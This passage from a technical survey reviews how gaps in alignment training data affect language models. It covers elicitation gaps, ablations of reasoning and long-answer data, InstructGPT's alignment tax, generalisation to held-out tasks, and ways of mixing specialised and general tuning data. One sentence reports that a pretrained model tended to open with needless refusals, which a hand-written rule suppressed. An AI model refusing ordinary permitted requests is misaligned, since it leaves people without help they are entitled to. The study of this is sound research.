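The study therefore gives good evidence of an elicitation gap. Changing the prompt, with no new training, raised text-davinci-003's score by 8.2 points, so the plain format understated what the model could do. The evidence that the gap exists because relation extraction was rare in the alignment data is much weaker, since a specialist labelling scheme can make a task both rare in the data and hard to express in a prompt.

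### Experiments that changed the training data

In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of missing data directly by removing one component at a time from the collection used to tune FLAN-T5 and Google's much larger PaLM model. One component was chain-of-thought data, in which the answer includes the reasoning steps that lead to it. They tuned the same three-billion-parameter T5 model with and without this data. Each cell in the table gives the score with the question alone, then the score with solved examples in the prompt. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 difficult tasks not in the collection.

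| Test | Full collection | Without worked reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks included in the collection | 73.8 / 74.8 | 73.3 / 73.2 |
| Reasoning tasks, with worked steps | 35.8 / 34.1 | 28.8 / 24.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, direct answers | 26.2 / 39.3 | 18.2 / 30.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, with worked steps | 33.9 / 35.2 | 18.2 / 12.0 |

Removing worked reasoning from the tuning data hardly affected scores on familiar tasks but greatly reduced scores on reasoning tasks. The drop was largest when the model had to write out its steps on unfamiliar problems. With solved examples in the prompt, the model tuned without reasoning data scored 30.0 on BIG-Bench Hard when it answered directly and 12.0 when it reasoned first. Its direct answers also scored about eight or nine points below those of the fully tuned model, so models learn more from reasoning data than how to lay out their steps.

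A second experiment suggests that the loss came from removing examples of reasoning in particular, rather than from removing data in general. Longpre and colleagues gave all the sources in the collection equal weight and left out one at a time. The reasoning score was 41.4 with every source included and 29.1 without the worked reasoning. Leaving out any one of the other five sources, some of which had far more tasks, gave scores between 38.6 and 43.4.

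The same study also removed training prompts that place solved examples before the real question, while keeping the subjects in place. The score on the MMLU knowledge test then fell from 52.4 to 38.7 when the test prompt contained solved examples, but only from 50.3 to 47.3 when it did not. This controlled comparison confirms the kind of failure that the AutoIndexer developers reported after training on instructions without solved examples.

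Alignment data can also lack long answers. By 2024, models could read inputs of 100,000 tokens, yet they rarely wrote more than about 2,000 words, even when the user asked for 10,000. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found this limit in all eight models they tested, using requests such as an article of a given length on the history of the Roman Empire. They suspected that the SFT data caused it. Only about 0.1% of the chat examples they studied had answers longer than 2,000 words, while over 1% of the prompts in a public log of ChatGPT conversations asked for answers of that length.

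The experiment used GLM-4-9B, a pretrained model with nine billion parameters, and 180,000 chat examples. Three training sets were made by removing examples with answers longer than 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words. The longest outputs of the resulting models were about 600, 900 and 1,800 words. The 500-word limit removed 28% of the examples, so having less data could have affected that model. The amount of data can't explain the difference between the other two models, whose training sets contained 98% and 99.9% of the original examples. Including about 3,400 more examples, all with answers between 1,000 and 2,000 words long, doubled the maximum output length.

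Pretraining had exposed the model to much longer documents, so it probably had some ability to write them. A test on GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, supports this. Without training it further, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4o plan an article and then write it one paragraph at a time, with the plan and the text so far in the prompt. It produced about 20,000 words this way. By its own scoring, quality did not drop, though GPT-4o may have overrated its own work.

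They then used this procedure to write 6,000 long answers for training. For comparison, they took 6,000 long documents from pretraining data, mostly web pages, and had a model invent an instruction to fit each one. The score below measures how closely an answer's length matches the requested length. It is 100 for an exact match and 0 if the answer has fewer than a third of the words requested.

| Training data | Requests for 2,000–4,000 words | Requests for over 4,000 words |
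|---|---|---|
| General chat data only | 25.7 | 0 |
| With 6,000 answers written by GPT-4o | 76.0 | 80.3 |
| With 6,000 web documents and invented instructions | 18.1 | 0 |

The answers written by GPT-4o solved most of the problem, although they made up only about 3% of the training examples, and scores on shorter requests barely changed. The web documents were just as long but did not help. Bai and colleagues attribute this to messy text and instructions that did not resemble what users ask. Whatever the cause, the result shows that a model does not simply write as much as the longest answer in its data. The long examples had to be good answers to realistic requests for the model to learn anything useful from them.

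The weighting of examples in the loss also mattered. If training gives each answer equal weight, a token in a long answer counts for much less than one in a short answer. The researchers found that this weakened long outputs, so they gave each token equal weight instead. How well training covers a task can therefore depend on the loss weighting as well as on the contents of the dataset.

These experiments show that missing examples can cause a gap in performance and that a few thousand suitable ones can close it, but not that every missing task produces a gap. Models follow many kinds of instructions that are absent from their alignment data. Worked reasoning and very long answers may have needed their own examples because they differ so much from an ordinary short reply.

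### InstructGPT's losses

Relation extraction and long answers are cases in which tuning failed to bring out an ability. Alignment training can also make a model worse than its parent at a task that the data neglects. The standard example is InstructGPT, for which Ouyang and colleagues measured the alignment tax on public tests. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, with DROP also requiring some counting and arithmetic. The translation test runs from French to English and uses BLEU. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models with solved examples in the prompt:

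| Model | SQuADv2 (F1) | DROP (F1) | French to English (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, the parent | 69.8 | 35.3 | 39.9 |
| After SFT | 65.9 | 35.9 | 35.1 |
| After RL on human preferences | 52.0 | 27.8 | 26.6 |
| The same RL with pretraining updates | 69.9 | 33.3 | 36.8 |

RL against the reward model caused most of the decline in scores. SFT lowered the model's SQuADv2 score by 3.9 points and did not lower its DROP score. After RL, the model scored 17.8 points below GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and 13.3 points below it on translation.

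Both kinds of task were scarce in the training prompts. Questions about a supplied passage made up 2.6% of the prompts, translation had no category of its own, and more than 96% of the dataset was in English. But scarcity does not predict the losses very well. Textual inference had no category either, but the same RL raised accuracy on RTE, a small textual inference test, from 61.4% to 71.1%. The score on a sentiment test stayed at 94.4%.

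Part of the measured loss may come from the style of the answers. F1 on these reading tests measures how closely an answer matches a short reference answer, so a correct reply in a full sentence scores lower than the bare phrase. The SFT model's results on DROP are consistent with this. With no examples in the prompt, it scored 15.8 and GPT-3 scored 27.5, but with examples, which show the expected kind of answer, it did slightly better than GPT-3. The preference-tuned model stayed well below GPT-3 even with examples, so either its style was harder to change or it had also lost some ability.

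To reduce the losses, Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary pretraining into the RL. At each step, the model also had to keep predicting general text well. To the objective given earlier for preference tuning, they added the term

γ log p(z),

where z is a passage of pretraining text and γ sets how much it counts. As the last row of the table shows, this restored SQuADv2 completely and recovered most of the loss on DROP and about three-quarters of the loss on translation. Labelers liked the resulting answers about as much as before. The repair was much less complete on DROP without examples in the prompt, where the score rose only from 13.1 to 15.2, against GPT-3's 27.5. It was not free either, because the extra updates roughly doubled the training time.

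Increasing β, which strengthens the penalty for moving away from the reference model, did not work as a substitute for the pretraining updates. Even with β at 100 times its default value, the smallest model's reading scores did not fully recover, and the reward for good answers dropped sharply. This is probably because the penalty applies only to answers to the training prompts. It does not directly discourage changes in how the model handles other text, whereas the pretraining updates do.

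The team restored the scores by adding general text to the training, rather than by adding reading tests or translation exercises to the alignment data. The parent model already had these abilities, so tuning needed to preserve them more than train them. Relation extraction and long answers are different, because the untuned model did not perform well in the required format.

### Extraction in current models

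Models tested in the first half of 2026 still had large gaps in information extraction, but the studies that found them did not vary the alignment data, so they can't show that it was the cause. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) tested relation extraction on nine benchmarks of general and literary text. They tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, on examples from the general benchmarks. It averaged an F1 of 0.83 on those benchmarks, compared with 0.69 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.66 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were both given a minimal prompt and no examples.

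This comparison is less favourable to the large models than the one from 2023. The earlier small models had received no relation-extraction examples, whereas Christou and Tsoumakas tuned their small model on data from the same benchmarks, from which it could learn how the annotators applied each label. They attribute its lead to adaptation to the task, and note that RoBERTa, an older kind of model that picks a label instead of writing an answer, also beat both large models after training on the benchmarks. The large models got only one simple style of prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap would close with multiple-choice prompts or a few examples.

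In the tests on literature, the best tuned small models scored 0.92 on a human-annotated set of biographical texts, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.83. The averages over this set and a second one, drawn from fiction, were 0.833 for the tuned models and 0.578 for GPT-5.4. GPT-4o had written the labels for the fiction set, so a model tuned on it may have scored higher partly by learning GPT-4o's habits. Giving one small model extra pretraining on literary text before tuning made no practical difference. The model had apparently lacked knowledge of the task's rules, which more literary text did not teach it.

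Structured output is a related problem. Businesses often want a model to turn a document into a record with named fields, usually in JSON, a format other software can read. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) reports tests of 21 models on text, images and recorded conversations. On text, the models mostly produced records with the right structure, but even the best got only 83.0% of the values exactly right. The lawyer with the supply contract could get a correctly structured record that gives the delivery date as 1 July instead of 1 June.

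Longer forms caused more basic failures. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested how well models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google extract data from PDF files. On a financial reporting form with 369 fields, no model produced a valid record. In another domain, 90% of the records were valid but only 12.5% passed the check of their contents.

Missing data may explain these failures, as with long answers in 2024. Short structured outputs are now common in alignment datasets, since a model that calls a tool usually has to fill in named fields, and tool conversations are a large part of mixes such as Rufus-Air's. Forms with hundreds of nested fields are presumably much rarer. But long forms are also harder, because every additional field is another chance to break the structure. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations with an experiment like LongWriter's, by adding or removing long forms and tuning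 the same model again.

The evidence on languages with little written material is weaker. InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages, which is consistent with its data being almost entirely English. Christou and Tsoumakas cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which language models still did poorly at relation extraction in languages with little written material. Languages that are scarce in alignment data are usually scarce in pretraining text too, so a low score may only reflect that the model doesn't know the language well.

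## How instruction following spreads to tasks the data leaves out

Models do well at many tasks that their alignment data leaves out, so tuning models on some tasks must improve their performance on others. Researchers measure this spread by removing a whole type of task from the tuning data and testing the tuned model on that type of task.

### Holding out whole types of task

Wei and colleagues tested FLAN on types of tasks left out of its tuning data. They removed one cluster of datasets, such as translation, tuned a pretrained Google model with 137 billion parameters on the other clusters, and tested it on the removed one. They repeated this for each type of task they tested, tuning a separate model each time. They also removed closely related tasks. When testing textual inference, for example, they left out paraphrase detection as well, because both tasks compare the meanings of two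 sentences.

The table compares FLAN with the model it was tuned from on five held-out tests. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for translation, which uses BLEU, and WebNLG, which uses word overlap with human-written answers.

| Held-out test | Parent, no examples | Parent, solved examples in the prompt | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
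| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| French to English | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| Choosing the ending of a story (StoryCloze) | 79.5 | 83.7 | 92.2 |
| Turning database facts into sentences (WebNLG) | 13.9 | 68.3 | 50.6 |

On the first three tests, tuning on other types of task helped about as much as putting solved examples in the parent's prompt. The parent therefore already had most of the ability, and after tuning, an instruction without examples was enough to bring it out. On StoryCloze, FLAN did better than its parent even when the parent was given examples.

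WebNLG is the most specialised of the five, with its own input format, and an instruction was a poor substitute for examples. With only an instruction, FLAN scored 17.7 points below its parent model, which was given three examples. FLAN caught up, at 68.5, only when its prompt also included examples. A model trained on the task scored 83.5.

Instruction tuning did not help with some types of task. Wei and colleagues ran seven tests of common sense and of working out what a pronoun refers to, and FLAN beat the untuned model on only three. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, the score fell from 57.0 to 56.4. They argue that pretraining already teaches a model to continue a passage, so an instruction adds nothing.

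T0 was a stricter test in one respect, because a single model was trained without four types of task at once. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, held out textual inference, pronoun resolution, sentence completion and choosing between the senses of a word. T0, with 11 billion parameters, improved on the model it was fine-tuned from on all eleven held-out datasets and matched or beat GPT-3, a model 16 times larger, on nine. It scored below GPT-3 on HellaSwag and on Winogrande, a pronoun test. When the team deleted the instruction from the HellaSwag prompt, T0's score rose from 33.7 to 57.9. Deleting the instruction made little difference on Winogrande, so redundant instructions explain only the HellaSwag failure.

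How well instruction following spreads also depends on the model. FLAN's tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at held-out tasks, and Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the training tasks used up the small models' capacity. But T0's method improved performance on held-out tasks at 3 billion parameters. Sanh and colleagues suggest that a different kind of pretraining and more varied prompts may explain the difference, but neither team tested these explanations.

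These experiments are good evidence that ordinary language tasks don't need their own examples in an alignment dataset. They are much weaker evidence about specialised tasks, because the T0 team excluded datasets that involve programming languages, structured annotations or expert knowledge such as biomedicine. Holding a task out of tuning also doesn't remove it from pretraining. Sanh and colleagues note that websites full of trivia questions with answers amount to training data for question answering.

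### Tuning on one narrow kind of text

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, went much further and left out every task but one. They tuned copies of two pretrained seven-billion-parameter models, Llama-2 and OLMo, training each copy on 374 to 1,000 examples of a single kind of text. They then gave the copies general requests from the AlpacaEval test. An AI judge compared each answer with one from the same model tuned on LIMA's broad set of examples. A win rate of 50% would mean the two versions were equally good.

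| Tuning data | Llama-2 win rate | OLMo win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Tuning on four of the five kinds of text produced models that answer general requests. A model tuned only on poems would write a biography when asked for one. The models tuned on chess games replied to almost everything with a chess game, possibly because so many games open with the same few moves. OLMo is the more informative model because its developers did not deliberately include instruction data in its pretraining.

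Some requests produced answers more like the narrow training data than others. The copy tuned on mathematics laid out its answers like its training solutions when a question resembled a school problem. Its other answers looked mostly normal, although they often ended with four hash signs and a number, as the training solutions do. If the same holds for a chat model tuned on contracts, it is more likely to produce a list of dates when asked to summarise a lease than when asked for a birthday poem.

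Two further experiments help to explain why so little tuning is enough. In the first, Hewitt and colleagues tuned Llama-2 on LIMA's answers with all the instructions deleted, and the resulting model won 43.3% of comparisons with the normally tuned one. Pretraining had already taught the model to match answers to instructions. Before any tuning, it rated the right answer to an instruction as more probable than an answer to a different instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned model. However, the pretrained model rated other kinds of text as more probable than the right answer.

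In the second, they did no training at all. They wrote a few rules by hand and multiplied the pretrained model's probabilities by those the rules gave:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x),

where w is the next token, x is the text so far and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. One rule made stopping more probable as the answer got longer. Another penalised tokens that the answer had already used. The last changed the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts, for example lowering "I" and "We", with which the pretrained model tended to begin needless refusals. This combination won 24.4% of comparisons, slightly more than any of the narrowly tuned copies of Llama-2.

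The rules contain no facts or knowledge of any task, so a model can reach a win rate in the low twenties just by stopping in time, not repeating itself and not refusing. These results therefore don't show that narrowly tuned models do specialised tasks well. AlpacaEval's requests are general, and the narrowly tuned models lost most of the comparisons. The judge's preference is also an uncertain guide to correctness, as Raghavendra's team found.

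When asked "How did US states get their names?", the copy tuned on recipes correctly traced Georgia to King George II. Another copy's answer was equally fluent, but it listed Georgia among the states named after Native American tribes and traced Kentucky to an explorer called "Col. James Kent".

Hewitt and colleagues conclude that a developer who tunes a model for one task should not assume it will do only that task, and should test its safety as thoroughly as a general chatbot's.

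### Learning a left-out task from a little data

Instruction tuning may help a model learn a missing task quickly, even if the model can't yet do that task. Gupta, Sawant and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Instruction Tuned Models are Quick Learners* with Tk-Instruct, a version of the three-billion-parameter T5 instruction-tuned on 757 tasks. They used 119 other tasks from the same collection, the enlarged Natural Instructions, and scored answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with reference answers.

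Without further training, Tk-Instruct scored 54.3. Training it on all 119 tasks together, with at most 200 examples of each (about 6% of the available data), raised the score to 70.4, almost equal to the previous best of 71.0. With all the data, the score reached 74.7.

The "previous best" was the team's own baseline, 119 copies of plain T5, each tuned on all the data for one task. Tk-Instruct, by contrast, had earlier instruction tuning and learned the new tasks together. A closer comparison is T5 tuned on the same 757 tasks without the instructions. After joint training on 6% of the new data, that model scored 65.6, nearly five points below Tk-Instruct. But only the input indicated which of the 119 tasks that model should do. When each task had its own copy, which removed this ambiguity, Tk-Instruct still led by 68.3 to 64.3. Instructions, which here included two solved examples, therefore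 seem to add about four points.

Gupta and colleagues also report that instruction tuning on the tasks together lowered scores in two categories compared with the best baseline, by 12 points for question rewriting and 23 for title generation. These losses appear to come from misplaced column headings in a table. The paper's appendix lists the same baseline scores under different categories, and the scores for individual tasks support the appendix. By those figures, the scores hardly changed, going from 67.9 to 67.6 for question rewriting and from 45.2 to 44.0 for title generation.

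In the runs with a separate copy of the model for each task, Tk-Instruct did worse than plain T5 in some categories. With all the data, it scored 44.6 on title generation, compared with 48.4 for T5, and 74.4 on judging whether a text answers a question, compared with 80.4. Nearly half of the loss in title generation comes from one of the 18 tasks, on which the score fell from 33 to 3. Earlier instruction tuning can evidently make a particular task harder to learn, but this study doesn't show that it causes large losses across whole categories.

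### What makes instruction following spread

How well instruction following spreads to a new task could depend on how many types of task the data contains, how varied its wording is, or how closely it resembles that task. These factors are hard to separate because adding tasks usually changes all three.

Tuning on more types of task generally improves performance on the types left out. Wei and colleagues held out three clusters of tasks and tuned on between one and seven of the others, adding those with the most datasets first. The average score on the held-out clusters rose with every addition except sentiment analysis, and it was still rising at seven. Because they added the clusters in one fixed order, it is unclear which helped most. Sanh and colleagues found a similar rise when they increased the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 and then 55, but the extra datasets came from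 well-known benchmarks and may have been more similar to the tests.

The evidence is mixed on whether training with more prompt wordings helps. Training T0 with one prompt per dataset substantially improved its performance on held-out tasks. Using an average of 5.7 prompts per dataset raised the typical score further on eight of the eleven test datasets. If the extra prompts made no difference and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would rise about 11% of the time. In FLAN's experiments, more prompts brought almost no benefit, perhaps because the prompts were less varied in style than T0's.

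It is also unclear how much the models rely on what the instructions mean. FLAN did much worse on held-out tasks when its tuning data had no instructions. But when Kung and Peng (2023) removed either the task description or the solved example from training prompts in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, performance fell less than expected, according to Hewitt and colleagues' summary. Some of the gain on held-out tasks may therefore come from learning what answers usually look like.

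Zhang, Wang and Charton (2025), in *Diversification Catalyzes Language Models’ Instruction Generalization To Unseen Semantics*, used an artificial task to separate the effect of the variety of instructions from that of the number of examples. The model receives a rule such as "replace aa with bac" and a string such as "caaba", and must apply the rule once, giving "cbacba". They trained small models from scratch on one million examples and changed only the number of distinct rules. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules failed on new rules, however many examples they had of each training rule, while models trained on more than 1,000 could apply new rules despite having fewer examples of each training rule.

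Models trained only on highly repetitive patterns, such as "aaabbbccc" with longer runs of each letter, failed on less repetitive ones, even when the training data contained many rules. Training on several narrow kinds of rule helped, but only when the total number of rules was large.

These thresholds don't carry over to ordinary alignment datasets, because the string models started with no knowledge. Hewitt's models began to answer general requests after tuning on one task, presumably because pretraining had already supplied the variety. But variety still matters after pretraining. Zhang, Wang and Charton also tuned Mistral-7B, a pretrained model, on data that was mostly mathematics and code. Its score on IFEval was 25.3 after 20,000 examples and 24.7 after 80,000. Replacing half of the 20,000 examples with ones from OpenOrca, a general collection, raised the score to 43.9.

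This result is compatible with Hewitt's because the two studies measure different things. Narrow tuning can make a model reply sensibly to a general request, but IFEval tests whether it obeys exact conditions, and more data from the same narrow domain did not help with that. Broader data also improved performance on code tests. With another pretrained model, 18,000 coding examples plus 2,000 general ones gave an average score of 67.1, slightly above the 66.4 from 75,000 coding examples.

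The similarity of training examples to the target task matters more when the task needs an unusual method or kind of output, as Longpre and colleagues found for step-by-step reasoning. Variety therefore seems more useful for requests in general, but it can't be relied on to replace examples of a task that is unlike the rest of the data.

### Obeying the form and getting the answer right

A model can answer in the requested form and still get the task wrong. In textual inference, for example, the model must decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Suppose the first sentence is "Delivery is due by 1 June 2025" and the second is "The goods arrived in May 2025". "Implies" is one of the allowed answers, but the correct one is "neither", because a deadline doesn't show when the goods arrived.

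FLAN's prompts listed the permitted answers, so obeying the form required only choosing one of them. These are the results on MNLI, a large inference test, for the version of FLAN tuned without any inference or paraphrase data:

| Model | Correct answers on MNLI |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3% |
| Parent, with solved examples | 43.7% |
| FLAN, no examples | 51.1% |
| FLAN, with ten solved examples | 60.8% |
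| Specialist trained on inference data | 92.2% |

Tuning on other tasks improved the accuracy of the answers as well as their form. Without examples in the prompt, FLAN was 7.4 points more accurate than its parent model was with them. It was still wrong about half the time, and a developer who checked only whether its replies were among the permitted ones would have missed every error.

FLAN's score, 41 points below the specialist's, doesn't prove that it lacked the ability to reason about sentences. Inference datasets have their own conventions, such as how strictly to read "implies", and a specialist learns them from its training data. The results for Tk-Instruct, which had no inference tasks in its earlier tuning, suggest that these conventions matter. Its score on 24 inference tasks was 63.0 after joint training on ten examples per task, 79.7 with up to 200, and 84.2 with up to 1,000.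 Such fast improvement suggests that the model already had much of the ability, though it may also have gained some new skill.

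## Combining general and specialised data

Adding examples of a missing task can usually correct a model's weakness at it, as it did for long answers, but the effect on other abilities depends on how the developer combines the new data with general data. Early evidence suggested that any loss could be small. Anthropic reported in 2022 that training a model to be helpful and harmless was compatible with specialised skills such as coding and summarisation. Experiments published in 2023 had more mixed results, which depended on the amount of data and the order of training.

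### Mathematics, code and chat

Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data Composition*, tuned LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on three datasets. These were a set of worked solutions to school mathematics problems, the programming collection Code Alpaca, and ShareGPT, which has about 86,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. They tested the models on GSM8K for mathematics, HumanEval for short programs, and MT-Bench for chat, in which GPT-4 marks answers out of ten.

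The team first trained the models on one dataset at a time, using amounts from 1/256 of the data to all of it. Chat ability appeared after about 1,000 examples and then improved slowly, which fits the LIMA result. Mathematics kept improving with more data at every model size. Coding improved irregularly in the two smaller models and steadily only in the largest.

Dong and colleagues then combined equal fractions of all three datasets. With 1/256 of each, the combined data generally gave better results than a single dataset. With all the data, the seven-billion-parameter model did worse in all three areas than copies tuned on one dataset. Mixing stopped helping that model somewhere between 1/64 and 1/16 of the data. They suggest that data from other sources adds useful variety when examples are scarce, but acts as noise when there are plenty.

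At least for mathematics, the amount of data mattered more than its proportion of the mix. Mathematics scores were almost the same whether the mix contained all the chat data or only 1/64 of it, as long as the amount of mathematics data stayed the same. Adding mathematics and code had no significant effect on chat scores. Coding scores did change with the amount of chat data, possibly because ShareGPT contains code in a different style from Code Alpaca. When the team removed conversations about code or mathematics from ShareGPT, the conflict in the full mix became weaker. This result supports their explanation, but the removal also cut the chat data by about a quarter, which may have helped too.

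### Training in sequence and the dual-stage method

Dong and colleagues also compared mixing with training on one kind of data after another. Each cell gives the score of the 7-billion-parameter model, then that of the 33-billion-parameter model:

| Training data | GSM8K | HumanEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 11.1 / 26.1 | 10.4 / 24.3 | 5.88 / 6.63 |
| Mathematics only | 49.1 / 57.9 | 6.7 / 15.5 | 2.53 / 3.18 |
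| Code only | 4.5 / 6.1 | 18.4 / 26.8 | 4.30 / 4.18 |
| All three mixed | 47.5 / 56.7 | 14.6 / 18.9 | 5.76 / 6.07 |
| Code, then mathematics, then chat | 31.4 / 47.3 | 15.9 / 24.8 | 5.72 / 6.73 |
| Code and mathematics mixed, then chat | 32.6 / 44.2 | 15.2 / 24.4 | 6.02 / 6.43 |
| Dual-stage method | 41.9 / 56.4 | 17.7 / 25.0 | 6.08 / 6.73 |

Mixing all the data preserved nearly all of the mathematical ability, but it lowered coding ability and, in the larger model, chat ability. Training on chat data last largely protected chat ability, but the smaller model then scored over 16 points lower in mathematics than the copy tuned on mathematics alone.

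The dual-stage method is a compromise. It first trains the model on all the mathematics and code, then on all the chat data with a small fraction k of the mathematics and code mixed back in. The scores above are for k = 1/256. The law firm with 20,000 contracts could do the same by tuning its model on all of them, then on general chat data that includes about 80 of the contracts.

In the smaller model, this raised the mathematics score from 32.6 to 41.9, recovering about three-fifths of the loss relative to the full mix. In the larger model, mathematics recovered almost completely, and chat was better than with the full mix. The second stage repeats less than half a per cent of the specialised data, so the gain probably comes from seeing those examples late in training rather than from the extra quantity. Ouyang's team had used a similar remedy by mixing pretraining text into RL.

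The coding gains are much less certain. Of HumanEval's 164 problems, the smaller model solved only four more than its counterpart trained on chat alone in the second stage, and the larger model solved only one more than its counterpart.

The best value of k depends on what the developer wants. Raising it from zero to 1/256 improved both specialised and chat scores. Between 1/256 and 1/4, the two scores moved in opposite directions, and above 1/4, chat scores declined.

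### Academic tasks and the quality of chat

Some kinds of data do more harm to chat than others. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Instruction Mixing for Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, took 20,000 examples each from Alpaca, Code Alpaca and P3, the collection of academic tasks recast as instructions. They tuned LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on every combination of the three. The academic score below is an average over six tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag. For chat, GPT-4 judged answers to 1,180 requests on eight qualities, which the team put on a scale from 0 to 100. Each cell gives the smaller model's score first:

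| Tuning data | Academic tests | HumanEval | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 / 58.8 | 13.7 / 15.4 | Not scored |
| General (Alpaca) | 56.9 / 61.0 | 13.5 / 15.1 | 60.6 / 64.0 |
| Code | 56.2 / 60.7 | 16.2 / 17.9 | 57.4 / 62.4 |
| Academic | 58.2 / 61.1 | 4.6 / 0.3 | 45.8 / 47.8 |
| General and code | 56.1 / 59.5 | 17.5 / 17.1 | 61.2 / 65.6 |
| General and academic | 56.9 / 61.0 | 13.8 / 8.3 | 58.2 / 61.0 |
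| Code and academic | 57.9 / 61.9 | 16.8 / 18.2 | 54.2 / 58.2 |
| All three | 57.1 / 61.0 | 16.0 / 20.2 | 59.6 / 61.4 |

Adding academic tasks lowered the chat score by 1.6 to 4.2 points in every combination. Adding code raised it every time, and the mix of general data and code gave the highest chat score in both models.

The scores for individual qualities help to explain the drop. When trained on academic data alone, the smaller model scored nearly the same for logical correctness as it did with general data (47.2 against 47.6), but much lower for completeness (29.0 against 48.0) and insightfulness (30.4 against 50.4). Academic tasks usually have short reference answers, so the model probably learned to write too little. The larger model also lost about four points in correctness, so short answers may not fully explain the drop.

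Tuning on narrow data can badly damage a model's coding ability, but including coding examples can prevent this. Tuning on academic tasks alone reduced the larger model's HumanEval score from 15.4 to 0.3. When the mix also contained 20,000 coding examples, the score was 18.2, slightly higher than with code alone. General data protected the score less, leaving it at 8.3.

Each dataset added 20,000 examples, so the three-way mix was three times as large as a single dataset. The extra size probably had little effect on the academic and coding results, because Wang and colleagues found that those scores levelled off after about 10,000 examples of each type. When they kept the amount of general data fixed and varied the specialised data, both scores peaked with 1.5 times as much of each specialised type as general data, and dropped slightly with twice as much. Coding therefore seems sensitive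 to the proportions of the mix in this study, as in Dong's.

### When general data helps a specialist

In *Specialist or Generalist?*, Shi, Su and colleagues (2023) tested whether general data helps when building a model for one task. They tuned LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on a general dataset first, then on 2,000 to 10,000 examples of the target task. The general data was either LIMA or GPT4-Instruct, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers by GPT-4.

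The four targets were nested, each narrower than the one before. The broadest covered 756 English datasets from the enlarged Natural Instructions. The others were classification, sentiment analysis, and sentiment in Yelp reviews alone. These are the results for the smaller model, measured by word overlap for the broadest target and by accuracy for the rest:

| Target | GPT4-Instruct only | 10,000 target examples only | Effect of adding general data |
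|---|---|---|---|
| 756 datasets | 25.5 | 54.9 | +0.96 on average |
| Classification | 53.2 | 80.0 | +1.53 on average |
| Sentiment | 68.7 | 90.7 | Slight loss in some runs |
| Yelp reviews | 91.7 | 98.1 | Almost none |

Tuning on general data alone left a gap on every target, and target examples closed most of it. When combined with target examples, general data added a little on the two broad targets and almost nothing on the narrow ones.

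Adding general data helped most when target examples were scarce. With 2,000 classification examples, adding GPT4-Instruct raised the smaller model's accuracy from 65.4% to 71.3%. With 10,000, the gain was only 0.15 points. However, the paper's results for 10,000 examples are inconsistent. In another experiment with the same model, target and number of examples, accuracy without general data is 78.1% instead of 80.0%, and adding 50,000 general examples raises it to 84.0%. The gain with 10,000 examples could therefore be negligible or nearly six points.

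The advantage was clearer when the test differed from the training data. On 29 classification datasets not used in training, GPT4-Instruct raised average accuracy by 6.1 points and LIMA by 2.7. General data also made the model less sensitive to wording. With 2,000 target examples, it improved average accuracy on rephrased instructions by 6.6 points and narrowed the gap between the best and worst phrasings from 4.0 points to 2.4. A test that uses only the training prompts would not show most of this benefit.

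The team tuned models on tasks that depend on recalling facts, such as answering trivia questions without any source text. Adding general data from GPT4-Instruct lowered the score, while adding LIMA, a general dataset written by people, raised it. To check whether authorship mattered, the team replaced the answers to LIMA's 1,000 instructions with ones from ChatGPT, and this version also lowered the score.

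Shi and colleagues attribute the harm to false statements in the machine-written answers. Since the instructions were identical, the comparison shows that the answers caused the harm. It doesn't show that false statements were the reason, because ChatGPT's answers also differ from human ones in length and style. Correcting the errors without changing the style would test the explanation directly.

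In reading comprehension, general data helped mainly when there were 2,000 or 4,000 target examples. In reasoning, it gave a small gain at every amount, averaging 0.65 points in the smaller model and 1.12 in the larger one. These experiments do not measure how well the models could still chat after training. This matters because the specialised data came last, and in Dong's study, later training tended to weaken what the model had learned earlier.

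### Training specialists and joining them

Many developers now train a separate specialist model for each domain and combine them afterwards. Each specialist can then have its own data and rewards, but the developer still has to fit all their abilities into one model without losing any.

The Chinese lab DeepSeek did this in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). It built specialist models for mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, three kinds of tool use, writing and general questions. Each started from the same pretrained model and was trained with large-scale RL. The specialist models then generated training examples for the final model, which had one more stage of RL that combined reasoning, tool use and human preferences.

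DeepSeek reports that training on the specialists' examples brought the final model to "only marginally below" their level, and that RL closed the remaining gap. It also says that combining RL into a single stage avoided the forgetting that occurs when stages run in sequence. It gives no scores for either claim in its account of the pipeline. Rufus-Air's developers ran their RL stages in sequence, but the two models differ in too many other ways for their scores to show which approach is better.

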